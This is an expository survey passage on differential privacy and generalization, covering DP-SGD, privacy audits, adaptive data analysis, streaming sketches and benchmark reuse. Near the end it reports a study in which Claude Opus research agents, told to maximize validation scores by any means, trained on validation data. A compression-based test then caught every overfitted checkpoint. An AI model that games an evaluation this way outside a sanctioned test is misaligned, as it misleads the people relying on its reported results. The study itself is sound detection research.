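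Noise can make this kind of learner private because changing one record moves its weights, and not only its losses, very little. In *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015) bound how far one record can move the weight vector and add noise in proportion to that distance divided by ε. In the earlier example of regularized learning, with L = 1, λ = 0.1 and 10,000 records, the weights move by at most 0.001. For a model with ten weights and ε = 0.1, the noise vector has an average length of 0.1, so it changes the loss on any record by at most 0.1 on average.

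Stability of the loss alone is not enough for this repair. Wu and colleagues give the extreme case of a constant loss function, for which every algorithm has β = 0. Replacing one record may still switch the output between two models that are arbitrarily far apart, and no fixed amount of noise would hide the switch.

A classifier can also be stable and still reveal its entire training set. Bun and colleagues give the example of a classifier that stores its training sample in its low-order bits. A stable learner computes its weights, rounds the first one to twelve decimal places, and writes the whole training set, converted to digits, after the twelfth place. This changes the weight by less than a trillionth, so the predictions and β stay almost the same, and the classifier generalizes as well as the original. But anyone who has the exact weights can read off every record.

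Now suppose a second program takes this classifier as input. It decodes the training set and builds a new classifier, which gives the recorded label on each training record and reverses the original prediction everywhere else. If there are two classes and the original is right on 95% of new records, the new classifier has a sample error of 0 and a population error of about 0.95. The second program increased the gap from near zero to about 0.95, although it had no access to the data except through the original classifier.

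Ordinary stability is therefore not preserved under post-processing, because a later computation may depend on differences between models that hardly affect the loss. In *Adaptive Learning with Robust Generalization Guarantees*, Cummings, Ligett and colleagues (2016) trace this to most classic definitions measuring distance between outputs rather than between distributions over outputs. Post-processing does preserve differential privacy, so if the first classifier were differentially private, the second would be too, and the second's expected generalization gap would be small. Deleting the low-order digits would not make the first classifier private, because when a weight lies near a rounding boundary, a single record can still determine its last published digit.

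### What differential privacy does not hide

Suppose a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer then raises the premiums of everyone known to smoke. Smokers are worse off by the same amount whether or not they took part in the study, because the finding is about the population and barely depends on any one participant. Differential privacy limits the additional harm from taking part. It does not prevent others from learning facts about smokers in general and applying them to a particular smoker, since a study that prevented this would be useless.

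Wu and colleagues examined a real case with models that predict a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, partly from genetic markers. An attacker who knows the patient's dose and background facts such as height and weight can run the model in reverse to guess a marker. At the same ε, their improved method added less noise than an earlier one, which made its predictions more accurate but also made the reverse attack work better. They note that this doesn't matter to someone who cares only about differential privacy, but is a serious concern for someone who wants genetic markers to stay secret. When ε is small, the attack works about as well whether or not the patient's own record was in the training data, so protection against it would have to come from elsewhere, such as limits on who may query the model.

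### Training networks privately

For a deep network, nobody usually has a good bound on how far one record can move the final weights, so there is no obvious amount of noise to add at the end. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) limits each record's influence at every step instead. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, set out the procedure:

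1. Choose a batch by including each training record independently with probability q.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each record in the batch.
3. Clip the gradients. If one is longer than a threshold c, shrink it to length c.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σc to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Move the weights a short way against the noisy sum, and return to the first step.

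Clipping limits how much one record can change the sum, as the fixed range of values did for the mean. Steinke and colleagues count two datasets as neighbours if one has an additional record, so the sums for neighbouring datasets differ by a vector of length at most c. Replacing a record counts as two changes. The weight update is post-processing because it uses only the noisy sum, and composition extends the privacy guarantee to the whole sequence of steps. The argument does not require a convex loss.

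The last task is accounting, which means working out the total privacy loss. Accountants of DP-SGD often measure it with the Rényi divergence, a distance between distributions that adds up neatly over many steps. For T steps, Steinke and colleagues quote a simple bound on one version of it:

T · ln(1 + q² · (e^(1/σ²) − 1)), or roughly T · q²/σ².

Suppose training takes 10,000 steps, each using about 1% of the records, with σ = 2. The bound is 0.28. If a given record is equally likely to have been in the training data or not, an attacker guessing which is true can be right at most 64% of the time. If every step used all the records, the bound would be 2,500, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. Random batches help so much because most steps don't use a given record, and an attacker can't tell which ones do.

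A network trained with a small ε cannot fit random labels. With ten classes, it has a 10% chance of correctly predicting the random label of a record it was not trained on. Adding that record to the training data can multiply this chance by at most e^ε, ignoring δ, so at ε = 1 the expected accuracy on a randomly labelled training set is at most about 27%. Ordinary network training can fit random labels, which makes uniform stability uninformative for it. DP-SGD avoids this problem when ε is small, but once ε exceeds 2.3 the bound is above 100% and no longer limits accuracy.

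### Auditing the guarantee

A proof gives an upper bound on ε. The true value may be much lower, or the bound may be wrong because of a mistake in the proof or a bug in the code. A privacy audit attacks the algorithm to find a lower bound.

The standard audit, as *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes it, compares many runs. Before each run, the auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to add a particular record, called a canary, to the dataset. An attack examines each output and guesses whether the canary was there. Suppose it reports the canary in 400 of 1,000 runs that included it and in 50 of 1,000 that did not. It reports the canary 8 times as often when the canary is present, so with δ = 0 the estimate of ε is ln 8, or about 2.1. Allowing for chance, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 1.7. This method takes thousands of training runs, which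 is impractical for a large model.

Steinke and colleagues replaced the many runs with many canaries. Their audit works as follows:

1. The auditor prepares m canaries and tosses a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. The developer trains one model on the included canaries and the ordinary data.
3. The auditor gives each canary a score, such as how much training reduced the loss on it.
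4. The auditor guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about the rest.
5. The auditor counts the correct guesses.

Each canary is equally likely to be in or out of the training data. If the algorithm is differentially private with δ = 0, seeing the model can raise the odds of either to at most e^ε to 1, so each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). This is 73% for ε = 1 and 98.2% for ε = 4. The chance of getting at least k of r guesses right is therefore at most the chance of getting at least k heads in r independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with that probability. If 800 of 1,000 guesses are right, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least 1.25.

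Group privacy would give a much weaker result, because it would treat the m canaries as one large change. The proof instead uses the connection between privacy and generalization. The coin tosses are a random sample, and a private algorithm's output reveals so little about them that they remain close to fair and independent given the output.

Steinke and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training photographs, using 5,000 canaries. For proven upper bounds of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit gave lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. These figures are for a powerful auditor who saw the weights at every step and could insert artificial gradients. They are also slightly optimistic because the researchers tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, which lowers the real confidence below 95%. The bounds were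 looser when the auditor could only insert images and see the final model, and adding ordinary training data loosened them further.

An audit can refute a guarantee. If someone claims ε = 1 and a valid audit finds that ε is at least 2, then barring an unlucky sample, either the proof or the code is wrong. But a low result cannot establish a guarantee, because a better attack, another dataset or a rarer output might reveal more. Keinan and colleagues describe three algorithms for which no finite ε works when δ = 0, but which look almost perfectly private in a one-run audit:

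- Name and Shame exposes one record completely, but the auditor has to guess about many others and learns nothing about them.
- All or Nothing publishes the entire dataset with a small probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. If p is 1%, even the best auditor expects to be right only 50.5% of the time.
- The XOR algorithm takes one bit from each person and publishes whether the number of ones is odd or even. Someone who knows all the other bits can work out the last one, but the auditor chose them at random and has not seen them.

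XOR-style interference is the main obstacle to auditing DP-SGD in one run, because every step adds many gradients together. Audits with many runs avoid this interference because only one record changes between runs. Keinan and colleagues prove that, with the right pair of datasets and attack, the lower bounds from many-run audits approach the true ε as the number of runs grows. An auditor with a finite budget still can't tell whether a low bound reflects strong privacy or a poor choice of datasets.

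The gap between the proven ε and the audited estimate can be very large for language models. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports audits of Pythia, a family of openly released models. These audits consistently gave higher lower bounds than the method of Steinke and colleagues, but in one setting with a proven ε of 5, the average estimate was 0.086. At ε = 5, an attacker could in principle guess a record's presence correctly 99% of the time, while an ε of 0.086 would allow about 52%. The audit does not establish where the model's actual protection lies between these two figures.

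## Reusing one dataset for many questions

The previous section showed that a single private training run generalizes. But analysts often reuse the same records many times and choose each new question based on what they have already found, a practice called adaptive data analysis. For example, a medical researcher might look for variables that correlate with a disease, fit a model to the promising ones, and then measure the model's accuracy on the same patients.

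In the standard formal model, an algorithm called the mechanism holds a sample of n records, and an analyst who cannot see the records sends it questions. Each question is a function q that gives every possible record a value between 0 and 1, and the mechanism returns an estimate of the population mean of q. This mean could be, for example, the share of patients who smoke or a classifier's error rate. The analyst may choose each question after seeing all the earlier answers. The theory's guarantees hold for any analyst, even one trying to provoke a wrong answer.

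Plain sample averages work well if the analyst writes down all the questions before seeing any answer. For one fixed question, the sample average misses the population mean by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²), by Hoeffding's inequality. Adding this up over k questions shows that, with 95% probability, every error is at most √(ln(40k)/(2n)). For 2,501 questions and 10,000 records, that is 2.4 percentage points. But the inequality requires that the question not depend on the sample, so it does not cover questions chosen using earlier answers.

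### A majority vote among random features

Suppose each of 10,000 records has 2,500 features and a label, and that all of these are independent fair coin tosses, recorded as +1 or −1. No classifier can predict the labels of new records with more than 50% accuracy. An analyst proceeds as follows:

1. For each feature, ask on what fraction of the records it equals the label.
2. If the answer is below one half, reverse the feature's sign.
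3. Build a classifier that predicts the label by a majority vote of all the features.
4. Ask what fraction of the records this classifier gets right.

If the mechanism returns exact sample averages, the last answer will be about 65%.

By chance, each feature agrees with the labels slightly more or slightly less than half the time. The average of n random signs has a typical size of √(2/(πn)), or about 0.008 here, so after step 2 a feature matches about 50.4% of the labels in the sample. Now take one record and count each correct vote as +1 and each wrong vote as −1. The total has a mean of k · √(2/(πn)), or about 20, and a standard deviation of about √k, or 50. The majority is right when the total is positive, which happens with probability

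Φ(√(2k/(πn))) = Φ(0.40) ≈ 65.5%,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With 10,000 features the apparent accuracy would be 79%. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, give a close relative of this example, in which an analyst fits a linear model to pure noise with d attributes and finds an apparent correlation of √(2d/(πn)).

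Only the last question depended on earlier answers, yet its error is 15.5 points. There are 2^2,500 ways to orient the features, and the analyst used the answers to pick one that fits this sample. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all these classifiers at once guarantees only that the error is below about 29 points. When questions can depend on earlier answers, the worst error of exact averages grows as √(k/n) instead of √((log k)/n). Liu, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis*, point out that two questions are enough to produce a large error if answers have unlimited precision. The digits of the first answer can encode the entire dataset, and the second question can then assign 1 to the records in it and 0 to all others.

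### The transfer theorem

Adding noise to the answers prevents this kind of overfitting if the noise makes the whole exchange differentially private. The analyst can choose questions in any way. As Dwork and colleagues observed, the analyst sees the data only through private answers, so the choice of the next question is post-processing and is also private.

The theorem that makes this precise is the transfer theorem. Suppose the exchange is (ε, δ)-differentially private for every analyst, and that with probability at least 1 − β every answer is within α of the sample average. Then for any positive c and d, the probability that some answer is further than

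α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

from its population mean is at most β/c + δ/d. This version comes from Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*. With α = 0.02, β = 0.0001, ε = 0.05, δ = 0 and c = 0.01, every answer is within about 0.08 of the truth with 99% probability. (When δ = 0, the d terms drop out.)

The proof uses a thought experiment about the transcript, which is the full list of questions and answers. Given the transcript, some datasets are more likely than others to have produced it, and this conditional distribution over datasets is called the posterior. In the thought experiment, someone discards the real dataset after the last answer and draws a replacement from the posterior. The replacement and the transcript have the same joint distribution as the original dataset and the transcript, so the answers must be accurate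 on the replacement as often as on the original.

The first step, which does not use privacy, shows that each answer is close to the posterior mean of its question, meaning the question's average value over replacement datasets. Suppose a transcript contains an answer that exceeds this mean by more than α + c. Then the answer exceeds the replacement's sample average by more than α + c on average. The excess beyond α is at most 1, so it is positive with probability at least c. Given any such transcript, sample accuracy therefore fails with probability at least c. Sample accuracy fails with total probability at most β, so these transcripts have total probability at most β/c. The same argument covers answers that are too low.

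The second step shows that the posterior mean is close to the population mean, and here privacy does the work. Take δ = 0. By Bayes' rule, seeing the transcript changes the probability that a given record in the dataset has the value x by the factor

P(transcript | the record is x) / P(transcript).

Differential privacy keeps this factor between e^(−ε) and e^ε, because changing one record can't change the probability of a transcript by a larger factor. The posterior mean of a question with values between 0 and 1 can therefore differ from the population mean by at most e^ε − 1. For positive δ, the difference may be larger by up to 2d, and the bound may fail with probability at most δ/d. Adding the bounds from the two steps gives the theorem.

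In the majority-vote attack, the first step holds because the answers are exact. Every dataset that could have produced the transcript gives the same final answer, 65.5%, so the posterior mean is also 65.5%. The second step fails because the 2,500 exact answers have moved the posterior mean 15.5 points away from the population mean.

### The cost in records

The simplest safe method splits the data and uses a fresh part for each question. To answer k questions to within α, it needs about k/α² records. Reusing all the data and adding noise to each answer takes far fewer. By composition, giving k answers from n records at total privacy level ε requires noise of about √k/(nε) per answer. This noise must be no larger than α, and the transfer theorem requires ε to be no larger than about α, so n must be at least about √k/α².

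Dwork and colleagues proved the first version of the theorem that holds with high probability, whereas McSherry's observation had bounded only the average error. Their proof bounds the moments of the sample average and requires a sample size on the order of √k/α^2.5. In *More General Queries and Less Generalization Error in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015), Bassily, Smith and colleagues reduced this to √k/α². They imagine a monitor that reads the whole transcript and outputs the question with the least accurate answer. The monitor's choice is post-processing, so the sample average of the chosen question should be close to its population mean, and if the least accurate answer is accurate, all the others are too. This argument gives only a constant probability of success, so they split the sample into several parts and discard a part once a checking procedure finds that it has led to a wrong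 answer. They also extended the method to any question whose value changes by at most 1/n when one record changes, and to fitting models by minimizing a loss.

For years these results had little practical use because their constants were so large that splitting the data worked better on all but enormous datasets. Jung and colleagues' proof lowered the constants. Under their bound, answering 10,000 adaptive questions to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 920,000 records with Gaussian noise, compared with about 6.4 million with splitting. For 100 questions, splitting still needs fewer records, about 41,000 compared with 80,000. *A bounded-noise mechanism for differential privacy* (Dagan and Kur, 2021) replaced Gaussian noise with noise that never exceeds a fixed size. This removes some logarithmic factors and allows about twice as many questions in a standard setting.

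A better dependence on α came in November 2026. Bassily and colleagues had concluded that any substantial improvement would need a mechanism that is not differentially private. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, kept privacy, but at a weaker level, and gave up the requirement that answers match the sample average. They proved that when a transcript is private in this weaker sense, there are weights for the sample records, all close to equal, whose weighted averages match the population on every question the analyst asked. The mechanism doesn't know these weights, but it can learn to do without them:

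1. It answers each question using its current weights.
2. A separate block of records checks the answer.
3. If the answer is wrong, the mechanism adjusts the weights.

Because the ideal weights start out nearly equal, the mechanism needs only about 1/α² corrections. The checking block can also overfit, so the mechanism arranges about log(1/α) blocks in a hierarchy, where higher blocks need fewer corrections. The required sample size is √k/α + 1/α², which matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

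The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, which can be large, so its last column shows only how the costs scale.

| Method | Records needed | k = 10,000, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact averages, questions fixed in advance | 1/α² | 10,000 |
| Fresh records for each question | k/α² | 100,000,000 |
| Noisy answers, Dwork and colleagues | √k/α^2.5 | 10,000,000 |
| Noisy answers, Bassily and colleagues | √k/α² | 1,000,000 |
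| Learned weights, Gribelyuk and colleagues | √k/α + 1/α² | 20,000 |

An analyst who knows how the questions depend on each other can do even better. The majority-vote analysis has only two rounds, since the first 2,500 questions don't depend on any answers. If the mechanism answers them from one half of the data and saves the other half for the last question, the reported accuracy will be within 2 points of 50%, with 95% probability. For r rounds, the algorithm of Dwork and colleagues needs about r · log k/α² records, even if nobody knows where one round ends and the next begins. It answers from one part of the data and moves to a new part only when a private check against a holdout set detects overfitting. Liu and colleagues built a tool that computes an upper limit on the number of rounds in an analysis from its code, which helps an analyst choose between splitting the data and adding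 noise.

### The limit near n² questions

At a fixed accuracy, a cost of √k records means that n records can support about n² questions. Hardt and Ullman (2014) and Steinke and Ullman (2015) proved that efficient mechanisms can't go much further, under the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist. (These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert.)

Their attacks first consider mechanisms whose answers depend only on the values of q at the records in the sample. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) calls these natural mechanisms. The analyst's questions assign random zeros and ones to all possible records. The proportion of ones varies from question to question, so the mechanism has to use its sample to answer accurately. The analyst then scores each possible record by how well its values have tracked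 the answers. A record in the sample contributes 1/n of the sample average, so its score grows by about 1/n per question and reaches about k/n after k questions. Chance alone produces scores of about √k, so the records in the sample start to stand out when k is about n². An analyst who knows the sample can ask a question that equals 1 on the sample and 0 elsewhere. A natural mechanism cannot distinguish this from a question that equals 1 everywhere, so it must get at least one of them wrong.

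Encryption extends the attack to mechanisms that can read the whole question. Each possible record includes its own secret key, and the analyst uses that key to encrypt the question's value on the record. An efficient mechanism can decrypt the values only for records it holds, so it has to act like a natural mechanism. If the set of possible records is large enough, the n² limit applies even to mechanisms with unlimited computing power.

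For smaller sets of possible records, a slow mechanism such as private multiplicative weights can answer exponentially many questions. It stores an estimated probability for every possible record and corrects these estimates when an answer reveals an error. This is impractical for records with 100 yes-or-no attributes, because there are 2^100 possible records.

Huh (2026), in *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions*, found an exception. It applies when we can sample from a known distribution and no record is more than 1/λ times as likely in the population as in that distribution. Simulations and designed experiments often meet this condition, because the features come from a known process and only the labels are unknown. With two possible labels, λ is 1/2. Huh's mechanism is efficient and needs only about log k/(λα⁴) records. It stores a list of past corrections instead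 of a probability for every possible record. The list is always short, so few lists are possible, and Hoeffding's inequality can cover every sequence of questions they could lead to. The proof does not use differential privacy.

The n² figure also assumes independent records. If the records are correlated, even a single question fixed in advance may be impossible to answer accurately, so theorists restrict the analyst to questions whose sample average would be close to the true mean on a fresh dataset. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) proved that, under this restriction, mechanisms that add independent noise to sample averages can answer only about n adaptive questions. In its construction, each sample contains a few distinct records repeated many times, so each answer reveals much more about any one of them than it would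 if no record were repeated. Other kinds of mechanism might be able to answer more questions.

### Why the noise must be random

Cohen and colleagues proved that a mechanism that uses no random bits, such as one that rounds its answers by a fixed rule, fails against an analyst with unlimited computing power. For every deterministic mechanism, there is a population and an analyst that force an error greater than 0.1 within about n log n questions, with probability at least 90%.

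The analyst knows the mechanism's code and can therefore compute what it would answer on any dataset. Suppose the population is uniform over 20n points. The attack on a natural mechanism works by elimination:

1. List every dataset that is consistent with the answers so far.
2. Put the points in order and consider the questions q₀, q₁, q₂ and so on, where qⱼ equals 1 on the first j points and 0 on the rest.
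3. Compute the mechanism's answer to each of these questions on each listed dataset.
4. Ask a question for which no single answer is shared by more than 90% of the datasets.
5. Remove the datasets that are inconsistent with the answer, and repeat.

Such a question exists because accurate answers must be near 0 for q₀ and near 1 for the last question. Only one point changes its value between one question and the next, so the answer can change only on datasets that contain that point. The answers therefore can't all jump from below one half to above it at the same step, so for some question the answers must be below one half on some datasets and above it on others. A point that appears in most of the remaining datasets would break this argument, but there are at most 5n/4 such points, and the analyst sets their values to 1 in every question. Each question eliminates at least a tenth of the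 remaining datasets. For 10,000 records, about 1.2 million questions leave a single dataset, compared with n² = 100 million.

Mechanisms that can read the whole question are harder to attack. Encryption doesn't work against them because a deterministic mechanism could use the keys and encrypted values as a source of randomness. Cohen and colleagues instead hide each point's value at a secret position in a long table of random bits. They choose the tables for successive questions together, so that datasets without the changed point almost always give answers on the same side of one half. In July 2026 they could prove the result only with an extra assumption, or for an extremely large set of possible records. They obtained the final proof of this part with ChatGPT (Astra 6), then edited and verified it.

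The result extends to mechanisms that use b random bits. The analyst treats the bits as part of the unknown dataset. This makes the initial list 2^b times longer, and the attack then takes about n log n + b questions. A mechanism that answers n² questions therefore needs about n² random bits, and that number is enough up to logarithmic factors.

A deterministic mechanism can do as well as a random one against analysts with limited computing power. It uses half of its sample to produce a short random string. To get each bit, it takes two groups of records of the same size and checks which comes first in alphabetical order. Either order is equally likely because the records are independent draws from one population. The mechanism can extract about 70 bits from 10,000 records. A pseudorandom generator then stretches the short string into a long one that no efficient test can distinguish from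 true randomness, and the mechanism uses the long string as noise when it answers questions from the other half of the sample.

To see why this is safe, suppose an efficient analyst could force errors when the noise is pseudorandom. The transfer theorem implies that the same analyst can't do so when the noise is truly random. Running the analyst against the mechanism and checking the answers on separate data would therefore efficiently distinguish the two kinds of noise, which contradicts the definition of the generator. The only obstacle is a sample that consists almost entirely of one repeated record, because no randomness can be extracted from it. In that case the mechanism can answer every question q with the value of q at that record. Cohen and colleagues describe this result as folklore and give a full proof.

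### Streams that react to earlier outputs

A streaming algorithm reads a long sequence of updates once and stores only a short summary, called a sketch. For example, a network monitor may need to report F₂, the sum of the squared packet counts of all addresses, which measures how concentrated the traffic is. The monitor can give each address a random sign and store only the signed total of the packets, rather than a count for every address. If two addresses have counts of 3 and 4, the signed total is 7, 1, −1 or −7. Its square is 49 or 1 with equal probability, so it averages 25, which is 3² + 4². Averaging the squares over about 1/α² independent sets of signs gives F₂ to within a factor of 1 ± α.

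This guarantee assumes that the traffic does not depend on the signs. A sender who sees the reported estimates can gradually learn the signs and exploit them. If updates can both raise and lower counts, and there are more addresses than sets of signs, some nonzero combination of counts makes every signed total zero. The monitor would then report 0 however large F₂ is.

The problem has the same structure as adaptive data analysis. The sets of signs are the sample, the state of the stream is the question, and an answer is accurate if it would also hold for fresh signs. Hassidim and colleagues used this connection in 2020 by running many copies of a streaming algorithm, treating each copy's random bits as one record, and publishing a differentially private median of the copies' estimates. Privacy keeps the later stream nearly independent of the random bits, so most copies remain accurate. The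 number of copies grows only with the square root of the number of answers that need protection, whereas it would grow linearly if each answer used a fresh copy.

Gribelyuk and colleagues applied their new mechanism to this problem. To give 1/α² adaptive answers, it needs memory of about 1/α², apart from logarithmic factors, compared with about 1/α³ for the 2020 method and 1/α⁴ for separate sketches. A real stream may need far more answers, so they divide time into intervals arranged as a binary tree. The sketch for each interval supplies a new estimate only when a check shows that the one from the level below is wrong, which happens at most about 1/α² times. The resulting algorithm estimates F₂ at every moment of a stream with insertions and deletions. Its memory in bits is about 1/α² times a power of the logarithm of the number of addresses, while the best earlier algorithm, also from 2026,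 needed about 1/α⁴. At α = 0.01, that is 10,000 compared with 100 million, before the logarithmic factors. Up to those factors, protection against an adaptive sender therefore requires no extra memory. Gribelyuk and colleagues verified their results in the proof-checking language Lean.

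## Reused benchmarks and AI research agents

Machine learning researchers publish scores on a benchmark and use each other's scores to design new models, often reusing the same test set for years. In theory, this kind of reuse can make the scores unreliable. If it did as much damage as the majority-vote attack, benchmark scores would by now predict performance on new data poorly.

In 2019, two studies looked for such damage. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily reused collections of labelled photographs, by repeating the original collection procedures. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% on ImageNet. But the models ranked in almost the same order, and improvements on the old test sets largely carried over to the new ones. If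 researchers had mainly been fitting quirks of the old photographs, the later improvements should have shrunk or vanished, so slight differences between the old and new photographs are a more likely cause of the drop. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public leaderboards with final rankings on separate data in over a hundred contests on the website Kaggle, and found little sign of serious overfitting.

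### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Two mechanisms from 2015 make reuse safer by limiting what people learn from the test set. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues designed the reusable holdout for analysts who explore a training set freely and check their findings on held-out data. It handles each question as follows:

1. Compute the average answer on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. Check whether the two averages differ by more than a threshold, with random noise added to the comparison.
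3. If they don't, return the training average, which the analyst could already compute.
4. If they do, return the holdout average plus noise, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

Suppose the majority-vote analyst has 10,000 records in each set, and the threshold is 4 percentage points. For each of the 2,500 features, the training and holdout averages will almost certainly differ by less than the threshold, so the analyst gets only training averages. The final classifier scores about 65% on the training set and 50% on the holdout set. This gap of about 15 points exceeds the threshold, so the mechanism returns about 50% and uses one unit of budget.

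The noisy comparison in step 2 uses the sparse vector method. Allouah and Duchi (2026) note in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the method's privacy loss depends mainly on how often a comparison exceeds the threshold. An analyst can therefore ask many questions if few of them overfit, and the transfer theorem guarantees that the answers are accurate.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where entrants mostly need to know the best score so far. The organizer chooses a step size, such as 0.01, and treats each submission as follows:

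1. Compute its loss on the hidden test set.
2. If this beats the best published loss by more than the step, publish it, rounded to a multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

Since losses lie between 0 and 1, the published number can change at most about 100 times, however many models people submit, and small lucky gains don't change it. The number of test records needed for a fixed accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, as it would if everyone had chosen their models in advance. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves, which would help explain the 2019 findings.

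### Few messages, little room to overfit

The Ladder needs no noise because its guarantee can come from counting possible messages. Suppose the final model depends on the test set only through one of M possible messages.

1. Fix the training data, the random seeds and the rule that turns a message into a model. This gives a list of M models that does not depend on the test set.
2. For any one model on the list, Hoeffding's inequality says that its loss on n test records misses its population loss by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²).
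3. The probability that this happens for at least one of the M models is at most 2M · e^(−2nt²).
4. Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

t = √(ln(2M/δ) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list has a test loss within t of its population loss, including the one the message selects. This bound doesn't depend on how many questions were asked to produce the message. With 10,000 test records and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 6 percentage points for a 100-bit message and 19 for a 1,000-bit message. The majority-vote classifier needs a message of 2,500 bits.

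In the Ladder, the message is the list of times at which the published score changed, with the new values. The score can change only a few times, so ln M grows logarithmically with the number of submissions.

Description length may also explain why reused benchmarks stay reliable without any such mechanism. Researchers may see thousands of scores, but the winning strategy is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimizer and a learning rate. In 2021, Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang proposed measuring overfitting by the length of the shortest description that would let an expert rebuild the model, where the expert knows the field but has seen nothing that depended on the test set.

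### Research agents that start afresh

Unlike human experts, who can't forget the results they have seen, an AI agent can start each run with only its training and its prompt to draw on. Bertran, Roth and Wu used this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) to test the description-length explanation. Their agents were all instances of Claude Opus, an Anthropic language model.

The agents worked on eight tasks: predicting income from census records, classifying synthetic gene-expression data, judging the sentiment of film reviews, classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, classifying ImageNet photographs, training an image generator, training a small language model, and training a reward model to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Each experiment had three stages:

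1. An explorer edits a training script, trains a model, asks for its score on a validation set, and repeats this for up to several hundred rounds.
2. Each time the explorer sets a new record, a compressor reads its logs and describes the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words).
3. A reproducer trains a model using only this prompt and the training data. It has no access to the validation set or the explorer's code.

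With 32-token prompts, the reproducer came within a relative 5% of the explorer's validation score for 38 of 41 records. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In one language-modelling run, the explorer had made about 30 non-default choices, yet 16 tokens were enough to reproduce its result. At 8 tokens, performance fell sharply. With an empty prompt, reproducers did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the short prompts carried useful information.

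The 5% tolerance is fairly generous, since it allows a loss of 4.7 points from an accuracy of 94%. The formal guarantee is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation records, the bound for 32-token prompts is about 19 points, and it covers only the reproducer's model. Bertran and colleagues point out that the bound counts every possible string of tokens, while the compressor uses a much smaller range of technical shorthand.

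In another experiment, the explorer itself received only one bit of feedback after each submission, indicating whether the model had beaten the previous best. On all eight tasks, it did as well as or slightly better than an explorer that received full scores, when both were tested on data neither had seen.

Here the bound applies directly to the explorer's own models. The run stops after 50 submissions or seven record scores, and the first submission always counts as a record. The seventh record can therefore arise from at most 14 million feedback sequences, the number of ways to choose the six later records from 49 submissions. With 5,000 validation examples and 95% confidence for all seven models at once, the interval is ±2.4 points for the first model and ±4.7 for the seventh. A sharper inequality for right-or-wrong scores gave intervals of ±0.6 to ±2.5 points on the five classification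 tasks. Validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points. Some of the intervals for early and late models did not overlap, which certifies real progress.

If the explanation is right, a short prompt should not preserve gains from overfitting. To test this, the researchers let explorers read the validation records and told them to maximize validation performance by any means. On some tasks, the researchers also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The agents trained on the validation data, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score.

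Reproducers then received 128-token descriptions of these strategies. The test flagged a checkpoint if the explorer's validation score beat the reproducer's by more than 5%. It caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 91%. This form of cheating is easy to detect because a reproducer can't train on records it doesn't have. The experiment is weaker evidence about overfitting that builds up slowly through scores alone. If Claude had memorized some validation records before the experiment, the reproducer would also have information not included in the prompt length.

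### Leaderboards with many criteria

Leaderboards compare language models on many tasks, and users may weight the tasks differently. Allouah and Duchi asked how many test records a leaderboard needs to report the best score so far under any weighting of d criteria. For fixed d and accuracy, the number grows with log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once d exceeds a constant multiple of log k, the number grows with √k, as it does for arbitrary adaptive questions. Between these two cases, it rises exponentially with d.

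The reason is that many more models can set records. Suppose models A, B and C have losses of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two criteria and arrive in that order. With equal weights, B beats A with a loss of 0.4 against 0.5. If only the second criterion counts, C beats B with a loss of 0.1 against 0.4. Each new model is the best so far under some weighting, though none is better than the others on both criteria. The longest such sequence can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. An attacker can attach an arbitrary question to each record and work out its answer from the published score. Even a leaderboard that names only the winner needs about √k records.

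Allouah and Duchi also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks. The attacker chooses two language models and submits thousands of random routers, each of which sends some prompts to one model and the rest to the other. The final router takes a majority vote among the routers that received favourable feedback. One version of the leaderboard publishes a router's scores on all criteria unless an earlier router was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The other publishes a router's average score only if it sets a new record.

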